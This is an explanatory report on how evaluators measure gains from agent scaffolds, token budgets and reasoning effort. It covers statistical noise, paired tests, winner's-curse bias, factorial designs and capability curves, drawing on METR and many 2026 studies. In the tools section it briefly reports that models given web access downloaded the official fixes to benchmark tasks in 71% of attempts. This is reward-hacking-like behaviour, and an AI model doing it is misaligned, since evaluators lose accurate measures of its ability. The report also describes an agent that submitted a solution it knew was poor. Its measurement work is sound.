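METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, server repairs, simple hacking exercises and science questions that the agent could research online. It had not used any of these tasks to develop its agents. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. Scores had levelled off by that point. In families with fewer than ten tasks, METR ran each task three times.

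With only pre-training, GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of tasks in a basic scaffold that could run commands and Python code. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, succeeded on 30% in the same scaffold. That gain was about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's most elaborate scaffold.

METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold in stages. It adopted OpenAI's own format for calling tools, then added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. Finally, it had the model propose eight actions at every step and chose among them with a reward model, a version of GPT-4 that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions. The final agent succeeded on 38% of tasks, an 8-point rise that was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve dramatically on a model that has already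 been competently fine-tuned for this kind of work. It also found that two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than its basic scaffold with the same model.

METR gave reasons why both gains may be overstated. It spent only a day or two finding a good prompt for the raw model, which may have exaggerated the rise from 5% to 30%. Its choice of tasks may have inflated both gains, because it picked tasks at a difficulty where its agents were likely to differ. It also included some task families only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded on at least some of the tasks.

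The 8-point gain may also be an underestimate. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's interface, and it left out obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the agent on human demonstrations. Its tasks didn't focus on dangerous capabilities, where OpenAI may have left more room for improvement. The comparison between models is also uncertain, because METR developed its techniques mainly on GPT-4 and then applied them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which might have done better with equal effort.

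Only part of the rise from 5% to 30% could be post-release gain, because it combines the effects of training before OpenAI first released GPT-4 in March 2023 with those of an update three months later. METR's stages also changed several things at once, so even a significant 8-point gain would not have shown which tool or prompt was responsible.

### Why 8 points is hard to detect

Suppose that two agents each make one attempt at 200 tasks and succeed on about 34% of them, midway between METR's 30% and 38%. The standard error measures how far a result typically strays from its true value by chance. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is

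√(2 × 0.34 × 0.66 / 200) ≈ 0.047,

or 4.7 points. By the usual standard, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 9.3 points here. An experiment of this size would miss a true 8-point gain about 60% of the time. It would take about 550 tasks to detect such a gain 80% of the time. On these assumptions, an observed gain of 8 points has a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to +17 points. METR's result is therefore compatible with no gain at all, and also with one twice as large as it measured.

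If both agents attempt the same tasks, evaluators can do better by comparing the results task by task. Some tasks are easy for both agents and some are too hard for both, so only the tasks with different outcomes affect the comparison. Suppose the new scaffold solves 30 tasks that the old one failed, and fails 14 that the old one solved. The net gain is 16 tasks out of 200, or 8 points as before. But the standard error is now

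√(30 + 14 − 16²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.033,

or 3.3 points, and the confidence interval runs from about 2 to 14 points. The same 8-point gain has become significant. If the agents' successes were unrelated, the new scaffold would typically win about 53 tasks and lose 37, and the standard error would be 4.7 points again.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired analysis wherever it is practical, since it requires nothing extra. The benefit is greater when the agents tend to fail the same tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score. For a model that solves 34% of 200 tasks, that is also about 3.3 points.

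Pairing does not remove the random variation in a model's own answers. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models with two scaffolds and two settings for temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. They ran each combination ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The best and worst runs of an identical configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate the variation, because small numerical differences in how computers run the model still made its outputs diverge, often within the first few per cent of tokens.

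Repeating each task and averaging the results reduces this noise. In Miller's worked example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowered the smallest gain that a paired test would reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Further repeats help less and less, because they don't reduce the noise that comes from the choice of questions. Pairing and averaging work best together. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Wang estimates that a difference between two typical models must reach 11 points to be significant with neither method, 8 points with either one, and 2 to 4 points with both.

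Evaluators can also calculate a confidence interval by resampling the tasks. From a set of 200 tasks, they draw 200 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference between the scaffolds. Each time they draw a task, they include all its runs with both scaffolds. They repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. Treating ten runs of one task as ten separate tasks is a common error that makes the interval much too narrow.

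Related tasks cause a similar problem. METR calculated its intervals by resampling individual tasks, but the tasks came from only 12 families. To draw conclusions about new kinds of tasks, an evaluator should resample whole families, although 12 is a small number to resample. Miller found that correcting for related questions tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

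### Reporting the best of many scaffolds

A team rarely writes just one scaffold. It tries many, and the one with the highest score has usually been lucky as well as good. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the measured gain of the best candidate overstates its true gain:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured gains, h² is the share of the variance in those gains that reflects real differences, and κ depends on the number of candidates (about 1.54 for ten). The formula assumes that the team has not already tuned the candidates on the same tasks, since such tuning would add to the bias.

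Suppose ten scaffolds are equally good, so h² is 0. With 200 tasks, success near 34% and the amount of agreement that Wang typically found, σ is about 2.37 points. The scaffold with the highest score will appear about 3.6 points better than it is, even though choosing it gains the team nothing.

The same bias can arise with a single candidate if the team keeps only changes that appear to help. If a change actually lowers the score by 2 points and the test has a standard error of 2 points, the test will sometimes show an improvement by chance, and the team will keep the change. By the paper's calculation, the measured effect in those cases will average about +1 point.

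Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, looked for this bias by tuning prompts for 11 models on mathematics and law questions. When they scored the best prompt on the same questions used to choose it, the results were on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. Some of that difference is probably a real gain from finding a better prompt, which the reference value doesn't fully reflect because it gives nearly equal weight to every prompt on the shortlist. The 0.2 to 1.8 point drop in average scores when they chose the prompt on half the questions and scored it on the other half is a better guide to the bias.

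Public leaderboards have the same problem on a larger scale. Each entry combines a model and a scaffold, and readers focus on the highest score. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified and estimated that luck had inflated the leading score of 79.2% by 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. A series of new records can therefore overstate how quickly scaffolds are improving.

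A team that tries many scaffolds can avoid reporting an inflated score by choosing the best one on development tasks, then testing only that one on tasks that were not used to choose it. The team should also report how many scaffolds it tried. An attacker can also choose the best of many scaffolds, but will get only its true performance, without the part of the score that was due to luck.

### How gains combine

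Users often apply several enhancements together, so evaluators need to know whether the gains add up. Testing each enhancement separately can't answer this. A factorial experiment can, because it tests the combinations as well. The simplest version has two factors and four configurations. In this hypothetical example, the factors are a new scaffold and a larger token budget:

| | Original budget | Larger budget |
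|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 20% | 30% |
| New scaffold | 32% | 50% |

The new scaffold alone adds 12 points, and the larger budget alone adds 10. If the gains were additive, the combination would reach 42%. It reaches 50%, so the interaction adds 8 points. One possible reason is that the new scaffold keeps notes, which let the model use a longer run.

The size of the interaction depends on the scale. In log-odds, the scaffold adds 0.63 and the budget adds 0.54, which together would raise 20% to about 44.7%. The interaction is still positive, but only 5.3 points. A combined result of 44% would have been above the prediction from adding points but below the prediction from adding log-odds. A claim that two enhancements "reinforce each other" is therefore incomplete without the scale.

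An interaction also makes it unclear how much of the total gain to credit to each enhancement. If a team adds the scaffold first, the scaffold contributes 12 points and the budget 18. In the opposite order, the budget contributes 10 points and the scaffold 20. Averaging the two orders gives 16 points for the scaffold and 14 for the budget. This is a reasonable convention, but neither average predicts the gain from adopting only one enhancement.

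Interactions are harder to detect than simple gains because their estimates combine the noise from four scores. With one attempt at each of 200 tasks and no pairing, the 8-point interaction has a standard error of about 6.5 points. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,000 tasks.

Real interactions can be much larger. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, Qwen3-32B solved 16.4% of tasks in a minimal scaffold at temperature zero, and 22.3% in a more elaborate one, R2E-Gym. The same change of scaffold lowered Devstral-2's score from 63.8% to 35.4%. An evaluator who had tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

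When every combination is tested, each added on/off factor doubles the number of configurations. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tests all eight combinations of three tools for translating mathematics into a proof-checking language. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), a study of interference between parts of a scaffold, tests all 32 combinations of planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-review.

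A fractional design needs fewer runs because it tests only some combinations of components. For an agent with four optional components, *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) uses 8 of the 16 possible combinations, chosen so that interactions between pairs don't distort the estimate for any single component. However, some of those interactions can't be told apart. The components must also be separate in practice. Two of the four in that study used the same checking program, so the experiment could not fully separate their effects.

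Interactions matter particularly for compute-equivalent gains (CEGs), because forecasters are tempted to multiply them. Suppose training the original model in the example with ten times the compute would add 20 points to its score. The scaffold alone then has a CEG of 10^(12/20), or about 4.0, and the larger budget alone has a CEG of 10^(10/20), or about 3.2. Their product is about 12.6, but the combination adds 30 points, so its CEG is 10^(30/20), or about 31.6.

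The product can also be too high, because two enhancements may fix the same mistakes. For example, a scaffold may prompt the model to check its work and so catch errors that a verifier would also catch. If the combination in the example had reached only 36%, its CEG would have been 6.3, half the product. Multiplying CEGs works only if each one is measured with the earlier enhancements already in place. In the original example, adding the larger budget to the new scaffold raises the score by 18 points, a CEG of about 7.9. Multiplying that by the scaffold's CEG of 4.0 gives the combined CEG of 31.6.

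Davidson and colleagues recognised that gains might compound in complicated ways but did not try to measure this. It can't easily be worked out from their survey, because many of the figures are lower bounds. For example, Minerva's fine-tuning has a CEG above 67 on mathematics, and above 2,000 with majority voting added. Dividing one bound by the other doesn't give the contribution of voting, since either true value could be much higher.

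## Scaffolds and tools

In 2026 several groups measured how much a model's results depend on its scaffold. Some found that changing the scaffold moved the same model's score by more than 20 points, while others found that it changed the score little more than rerunning the same scaffold did. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the groups compared different scaffolds on different kinds of task.

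### What each part can add

In every agent scaffold, the model acts and observes the result in a loop. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) measured what this loop adds in machine-learning engineering. The tasks came from MLE-bench, a set of past data-science competitions in which an agent has to train a model to predict hidden data. In one condition, the language model read a description of the task and data, then wrote a complete program in a single reply. If the program crashed, the scaffold sent back the error message. In the other condition, the model could open files, run commands and debug its own code. Both conditions allowed six hours per task. Access to files and a command line had the largest effect of any change in the study and helped the weaker Gemma 4 as well as the strongest models.

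In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from mini-SWE-agent, a loop that gives the model a command line and little else, and added other parts one at a time. They used ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which the model recreates an existing program from scratch and can run the original to see how it behaves. With mini-SWE-agent alone, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.1%.

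| Part added | Qwen3.7-Max (points) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (points) | Change in input tokens (Qwen, DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.6 | +3.5 | +8%, +19% |
| To-do list | small gain | small gain | +21%, +4% |
| Written procedures that the model can open when needed | small gain | larger gain | +13%, +3% |
| Compression of the history | −4.9 | −3.9 | −54%, −77% |
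| Helper agents for general software roles | loss | loss | +10%, +52% |
| Helper agents designed for this kind of task | +5.9 | +4.5 | +7%, −10% |
| All of these together | +7.4 | +6.2 | +16%, +7% |

The file tools helped even though the model could already do the same things from the command line, but such overlapping tools don't always help. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, removed the editing tools from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and separately removed the command line. Each time, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on 45 hard software problems. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. A tool is more likely to matter if it gives the model access to something new, such as the web, but that access may include the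 answers. When Liu and Han allowed web access in early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off the network.

Context management determines what the model can still see during a long task. A model can only read a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so a scaffold may have to shorten or summarise the history. Doing this on ProgramBench cut input tokens by more than half but lowered the scores. Hu and colleagues suggest that the summaries left out requirements the model needed later. The agents also stopped sooner (with Qwen3.7-Max, after 62 steps instead of 104), so some of the drop in scores may come from doing less work.

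Shortening the history can instead help when a model is searching for a better solution by trial and error. In one set of optimisation tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had to work out a hidden judge's preferences from a limited number of scores. When given a large budget and no intervention, it stopped with much of the budget unused. Frequent summaries kept it working longer and raised its final score, as did handoffs, in which a fresh copy of the model takes over with a note from the previous one. Combining handoffs with a prompt saying that high scores were achievable roughly doubled performance at every budget. Requiring the model to use 95% of its budget before finishing worked poorly, because it used up the remaining budget by retesting old attempts. Summaries therefore seem to help when the history is mostly failed attempts, but hurt when it contains a detailed specification.

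Memory lets an agent use information from earlier work, but more of it doesn't always improve performance. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had agents solve seven practice mazes before a scored one, all in one continuous session. The practice lowered GPT-5.5's scores in all four comparisons and raised the newer GPT-5.6-sol's scores in three of four.

Rodionov also changed one instruction, so that the agent was told to stop and report any difficulty instead of continuing until it had completed the task. No human read the reports, and a script replied with a reminder of the goal and an instruction to carry on. The change added between 1.4 and 7.3 points on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, scores changed by between −1.5 and +2.3 points. The agent used 2–52% more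 tokens on the puzzles, weighted by price, so extra compute may explain part of the gain there.

Planning added little in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, and a plan can also lead an agent to persist with a poor solution. In one run that METR examined, Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that its solution was poor only at the last step of a four-step plan, then submitted it anyway.

Helper agents are separate calls to a model, each with its own history, that do part of the work and report back. On ProgramBench, the useful ones studied the original program's behaviour, compared its output with the new program's and checked the final submission. They mainly corrected how much the model explored. On one task, the model with the basic scaffold ran the original program only 3 times before writing its own version, which passed 62% of the tests. With the full scaffold, it ran the original 45 times and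 its version passed 75%. On another task, the full scaffold cut the number of trial runs from 133 to 43 and raised the share of tests passed from 25% to 68%.

General-purpose helpers with roles such as "architecture design" made the results worse. Brilliantov and colleagues also found no benefit from teamwork. On 14 of their harder tasks, a single agent won a medal 55.7% of the time. The rate was 45.2% when the agent was encouraged to delegate, a difference that could be due to chance. Three agents working in parallel and messaging each other won a medal 33.3% of the time.

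A review step may not need a second agent. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that runs in which the model tested its code after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success, with scaffold, programming language and run length held constant. This is a correlation, and models may be more likely to run final tests when the work has gone well.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared whole scaffolds on a benchmark of questions for a general assistant. GAIA's questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each:

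- ReAct is a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.
- Planner-actor-rater gives the same model three roles. It writes a plan, carries out the plan with tools, then judges the answer and sends it back if it needs more work.
- Planner-executor has the model write a complete plan without tools, then start afresh and follow it.

The table shows accuracy on the 86 harder questions, leaving out runs that failed because of a software fault.

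| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

The largest gap is 28 points, between ReAct and planner-actor-rater with Claude Opus 4.7, but this figure excludes runs that ended because of a software fault. Midway through the experiment, Anthropic's interface began to return an unexpected error code when the model failed to fetch a web page. This ended 314 runs, all with Anthropic models in the two planning scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures lowers Opus's score with planner-actor-rater from 84% to 70% and halves the gap to 14 points, but it penalizes the scaffold for a fault in other software. Excluding them may overstate the scaffold's score, because the fault mostly occurred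 after the scaffold had trimmed a long history, and long runs tend to be on hard questions. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two had web search and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effects of the loop and the tools. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus's scores with them differ by about 1 point. Haiku scores 26 points higher with planner-actor-rater, and Gemini scores 11 points higher with planner-executor. A scaffold's structure can clearly matter a great deal, but Opus's 28-point gap is weak evidence of that.

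The best scaffold also depends on the model. Planner-executor came first with Gemini and GPT-5.5 but last with Haiku. Starace tested this with a regression that predicts success from the model, the scaffold and the combination of the two, and rejected the hypothesis that scaffolds have the same effect on every model (p < 0.0001). The planning scaffolds won with fewer tool calls. On the harder questions, planner-actor-rater averaged 9 per attempt and planner-executor 6, compared with 22 for ReAct. However, Starace had switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, and a separate planning step may add less to a model that already plans in its reasoning.

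### How much the baseline matters

In 2026 Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on several agent benchmarks. The leaderboard usually runs each model in two scaffolds, one built for the benchmark and one general-purpose. In the strongest cases, the specialised scaffold matched the general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance normally falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving equals roughly two years of progress.

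In a regression on accuracy, cost and choice of benchmark together explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the scaffold as a variable improved the fit more than adding the AI model did.

Both findings depend on the general-purpose scaffold with which the specialised ones were compared. It makes the model take every action by writing Python code, even to search the web. Gundlach and colleagues point out that their results are relative to this baseline, and that almost any scaffold would look remarkable next to one without tools. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* lists figures from the same leaderboard that suggest this baseline was poor for software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small set of software problems in a scaffold called SWE-agent and 34% in the general-purpose one. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12% respectively. These gaps show how far a badly matched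 scaffold can understate a model's ability, but they are weak evidence of how much a new scaffold would improve on a good one.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* gives the opposite ranking. Across 642 software tasks, differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. These percentages depend on which models and scaffolds were tested. Adding a broken scaffold would raise the scaffold's share, and adding a much weaker model would raise the model's. Neither analysis can therefore settle whether scaffolds generally matter more than models.

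The evidence that scaffolds affect resource use is more consistent. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found up to a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task, while success rates with the same model differed by 0 to 8 percentage points. *BankerToolBench* (2026) reports the same pattern in investment banking, where scaffolds affected quality modestly and running time substantially. Liu and Han found smaller differences, from under 10% with some models to three- or fourfold with another.

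Liu and Han also found that Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends 800. But each step also resends the history, so a scaffold with shorter instructions and tool descriptions can still use more tokens overall if the model takes more steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens of the three scaffolds tested.

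### Elaborate scaffolds against simple loops

METR usually measures time horizons with two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Triframe has the model propose several actions before each step, rate them and carry out only the best. Some readers doubted the results because companies have put far more work into products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In February 2026, METR tested both products on its own tasks. When it resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of samples with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

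METR checked whether its tests had put the products at a disadvantage. It read through their worst failures and rescored correct answers that the scoring program had rejected for stray spaces or line breaks. It also raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, which barely changed the result. Both products were still at a disadvantage because they are meant for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. METR also did not test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained specifically for Codex.

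Liu and Han reran the same scaffold with nothing changed, a control that most comparisons lack. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as an identical rerun. Switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they ruled out a true difference of more than 5 points in 8 of 12 comparisons.

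The two clear exceptions both involved OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points, probably because it did not resume replies that had hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, but the two were within 2 points of each other on the larger set.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports much larger differences. It compares seven scaffolds on three models, with three runs of 350 tasks for each pair, and the largest gap is 24.3 points. That gap is too large to be due to chance, but poor connections between the scaffold and the benchmark might explain it. Liu and Han note that one scaffold in that project scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. If an evaluator spends a week connecting one scaffold and an hour on another, the difference in scores will partly reflect the difference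 in effort.

In machine-learning engineering, a simple agent did better than more elaborate ones. Brilliantov and colleagues built an agent that works in one continuous session, with a command line, a few small tools and a reminder to keep going. They compared it with four published systems that add search trees or teams of agents, using the same models, hardware and 24-hour limit. With GLM 5.2, the simple agent won medals in 62.5% of competitions and the best published system in 47.1%. No published system did significantly better than the simple agent with any of the strongest models. The researchers may have given their own agent an advantage because they knew it best, although they fixed bugs in the other systems and tried several configurations. Their agent's model calls cost about $12 per run, compared with $2 for one of the published systems, because it kept resending its growing history.

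These results suggest that a competent loop with a command line already provides most of the gain possible from a scaffold on familiar technical tasks. Similarly, in METR's 2024 experiment with GPT-4, several upgrades to a basic scaffold added a statistically insignificant 8 points.

### Whether the gains shrink as models improve

Developers now train models to use tools, debug code and work through long sessions. A scaffold that provides these skills should add less to a model that already has them. The opposing view is that better models can use more complex scaffolds, so the gains will last or even grow.

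Leaderboard results for SWE-bench Verified support the first view. Hu and colleagues found that OpenHands, a full-featured scaffold, beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, lists scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) describes an automated search for better scaffolds that found no improvement for a model already solving 70.8% of Terminal-Bench. Brilliantov and colleagues found weak evidence of the same trend on MLE-bench. A published system outscored their simple agent on average with only one model, the small Gemma 4 31B, and that difference could be chance.

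A gain may also shrink because there is less room for improvement near the top of the scale. Measuring the share of remaining failures that a scaffold removes can check for this. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mini-SWE-agent failed 47.2% of tasks, and OpenHands removed 29% of those failures. With Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenHands removed 16% of mini-SWE-agent's failures, so limited room for improvement does not fully explain the smaller gain on this benchmark.

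The same check reverses the trend in Rodionov's experiment, which compared the general agent that reports difficulties with an agent specialised for ARC-AGI-3. The specialised scaffold contained no extra rules or solutions, but it organised the record by level and attempt, required the model to keep a written description of how the game worked, and restarted lost games itself. Its lead fell from 18.3 points with GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort to 6.9 points with GPT-5.6-sol at maximum effort. With the newer model, however, the general agent already scored 91.0 out of 100, so the specialised scaffold closed 76% of the distance to a perfect score, compared with 28% with the older model.

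The specialised agent cost 4.5 times as much to run as the general one with the older model, but only 1.5 times as much with the newer one. Rodionov could not separate the benefits of better organisation and extra compute. But simply having a script, rather than the model, restart lost games recovered between a third and three-fifths of the gap. The model already had the rule about restarting but did not apply it as well as the script did.

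The type of task explains much of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues ran the same models and scaffolds on several benchmarks. With Qwen3.7-Max, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 2.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, where the model fixes a specific problem in existing code, and by 8.8 points on ProgramBench, where it writes a whole program. Weaker models got no such benefit from OpenCode on ProgramBench, so the gain there grew as models improved. Fixing bugs follows a fairly standard routine, and developers have probably trained their models heavily on it. Writing a large program from scratch leaves more for a scaffold to organise, but only a capable model can use that help.

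The measured gain depends just as much on the starting scaffold. Brilliantov and colleagues found a large gain from adding a command line and no significant gain from adding search trees after that. Researchers will therefore find that scaffolds help much more if they start from a bare chat interface than if they start from a working coding agent. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), which tested small models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion weights, the benefit of a scaffold rose or fell with model size depending on the baseline.

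Differences between model families can also look like a trend. In Starace's results, planner-actor-rater clearly beat ReAct on the harder questions with all three Anthropic models, but not with Gemini or GPT-5.5. In Hu and colleagues' experiments on SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage shrank steadily across successive Qwen models. With DeepSeek models, it was small at first, grew, then almost vanished. A comparison of only two or three models could have shown the advantage either growing or shrinking.

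Developers' training may be one reason a model performs better in some scaffolds than in others. Liu and Han cite a finding that models fine-tuned on transcripts from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when run in another. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic gains an advantage by training Claude inside Claude Code. So far the effect looks small for the strongest models. On Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

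*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) distinguishes between two kinds of scaffold component. Some compensate for a weakness, such as step-by-step instructions for a task the model handles badly, and better training can make these unnecessary. Others do something that training doesn't replace, such as managing the model's context when a task is longer than its context window. Overall, the evidence suggests that gains from scaffolds shrink with newer models on familiar, well-defined tasks that start from a competent scaffold, but last on long, open-ended ones. It covers too few generations of models to estimate how fast the gains shrink.

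### Reporting more than one scaffold

Evaluators who use a single scaffold can rank models incorrectly. On Starace's harder questions, GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by 20 points when both use ReAct, but Opus leads by 2 points when each model uses its best scaffold. An evaluator who ran only ReAct would also underestimate Opus's ability on these questions, because it scores 56% with ReAct but can reach 84% with a different scaffold and set of tools.

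Gundlach and colleagues recommend choosing the scaffold to suit the question. To predict a model's performance in ordinary use, evaluators should fix the scaffold that people will actually use. To estimate the most a system can do, they should run several scaffolds and take the best score. It makes sense to report both scores for a released model, because the fixed scaffold makes results comparable over time and the best score is closer to what a determined user could achieve.

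Three or four scaffolds that differ in design are more informative than ten variants of one. A reasonable set would include a minimal loop with a command line, the developer's own product and a scaffold built for the type of task. Each needs the same token budget, a similar amount of effort to connect it to the benchmark, and the same tools, unless the evaluators are testing the tools. At least one should run twice so that readers can compare the gap between scaffolds with the gap between identical runs. Evaluators should also publish the cost per solved task, where scaffolds often differ most.

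Keeping development tasks separate from the final test is particularly important when a program searches for the best scaffold. *Self-Harness* (2026) reports gains of up to 40.6 points from such a search, including improvements on tasks not used in the search. But in *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026), overfitting and extra inference compute accounted for more than half of the gain in 14 of the 21 settings where a search produced a significant improvement.

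Reporting both scores also helps evaluators interpret later changes. Suppose a model scores 40% in the fixed scaffold and 50% in the best one at release. A year later, with the same token budget, the fixed-scaffold score is still 40% and the best score is 65%. The model has probably not changed, so the 15-point rise probably comes from better scaffolds. If the fixed-scaffold score had also risen, evaluators would first need to rule out an unannounced change to the model.

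## Longer runs and more reasoning tokens

The simplest way to get more out of a released model is to let it work longer. The user only has to raise a limit, without writing a new scaffold or changing the weights. If a model fails a task with a budget of 2 million tokens but would have passed with 20 million, it could have passed on the day of its release. The difference is therefore an elicitation gap rather than post-release gain, although falling token prices may later let more people afford the larger budget.

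### How one run uses more compute

A model can write more reasoning within a single call before it answers or acts. Developers often let users control the amount of reasoning with an effort setting, and evaluators can cap it separately from the rest of the run. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, whatever the budget for the whole attempt. A longer run also contains more calls.

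Extra calls use many tokens because each one resends the history. Suppose every step adds 2,000 tokens. After 100 steps, the history is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 10 million tokens in total. After 200 steps, the total is about 40 million. Counting every token processed, as McFadyen and colleagues do, therefore gives a very different budget from counting only the tokens the model writes.

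Runs this long also exceed the model's context window, so the scaffold has to summarise the history (context compaction). In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, this happened whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among their models. Compaction also limits how large each call can grow, so the total rises roughly in proportion to the number of steps. However, summarising loses detail, as it did on ProgramBench.

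### Reading a capability curve

A capability curve gives the success rate at every budget up to some cap. McFadyen and colleagues build it from runs that all have the same high cap. For run i, let sᵢ be the final score (1 for success and 0 for failure) and κᵢ the number of tokens used when the run first reached that score. The run's score at a budget of t tokens is

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

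The capability curve is the average over all N runs:

S(t) = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ(t).

To see whether the curve is still rising at the cap, they compare the score there with the score at half the cap:

g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2).

Dividing the gain from the last doubling of tokens by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, converts it to points per tenfold increase. They treat a gain below 1 point per tenfold increase as a plateau.

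Suppose an evaluator makes 50 runs with a cap of 10 million tokens. Ten succeed within 1 million tokens, 20 within 5 million and 23 within 10 million, for success rates of 20%, 40% and 46%. Doubling the budget from 5 to 10 million tokens added 6 points, a slope of about 20 points per tenfold increase (6/0.301). The success rate has not plateaued, and 46% is a lower bound on what the model can do in this scaffold. If the slope held, another doubling would raise the rate to 52%, but this is probably optimistic because the curve is already flattening, from a slope of about 29 points per tenfold increase between 1 and 5 million tokens.

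In small tests, a single successful run can decide whether a model counts as still improving under the 1-point threshold. With 50 runs, one success in the last doubling adds 2 points, which gives a slope of 6.6. McFadyen and colleagues ran 12 problems from FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, five times each per condition. One late success in those 60 runs gives a slope of 5.5.

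The method is also biased at small token budgets, because it estimates performance at every budget from the same long runs. A model with 10 million tokens may explore before answering, but it might answer sooner if it were told it had only 1 million. METR's (2026) review of capability metrics recommends telling agents their budget and how they will be scored, although it is unclear how much difference this makes.

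At the high end, the curve can overstate success rates. It can never fall, because a run keeps its credit for a correct answer even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

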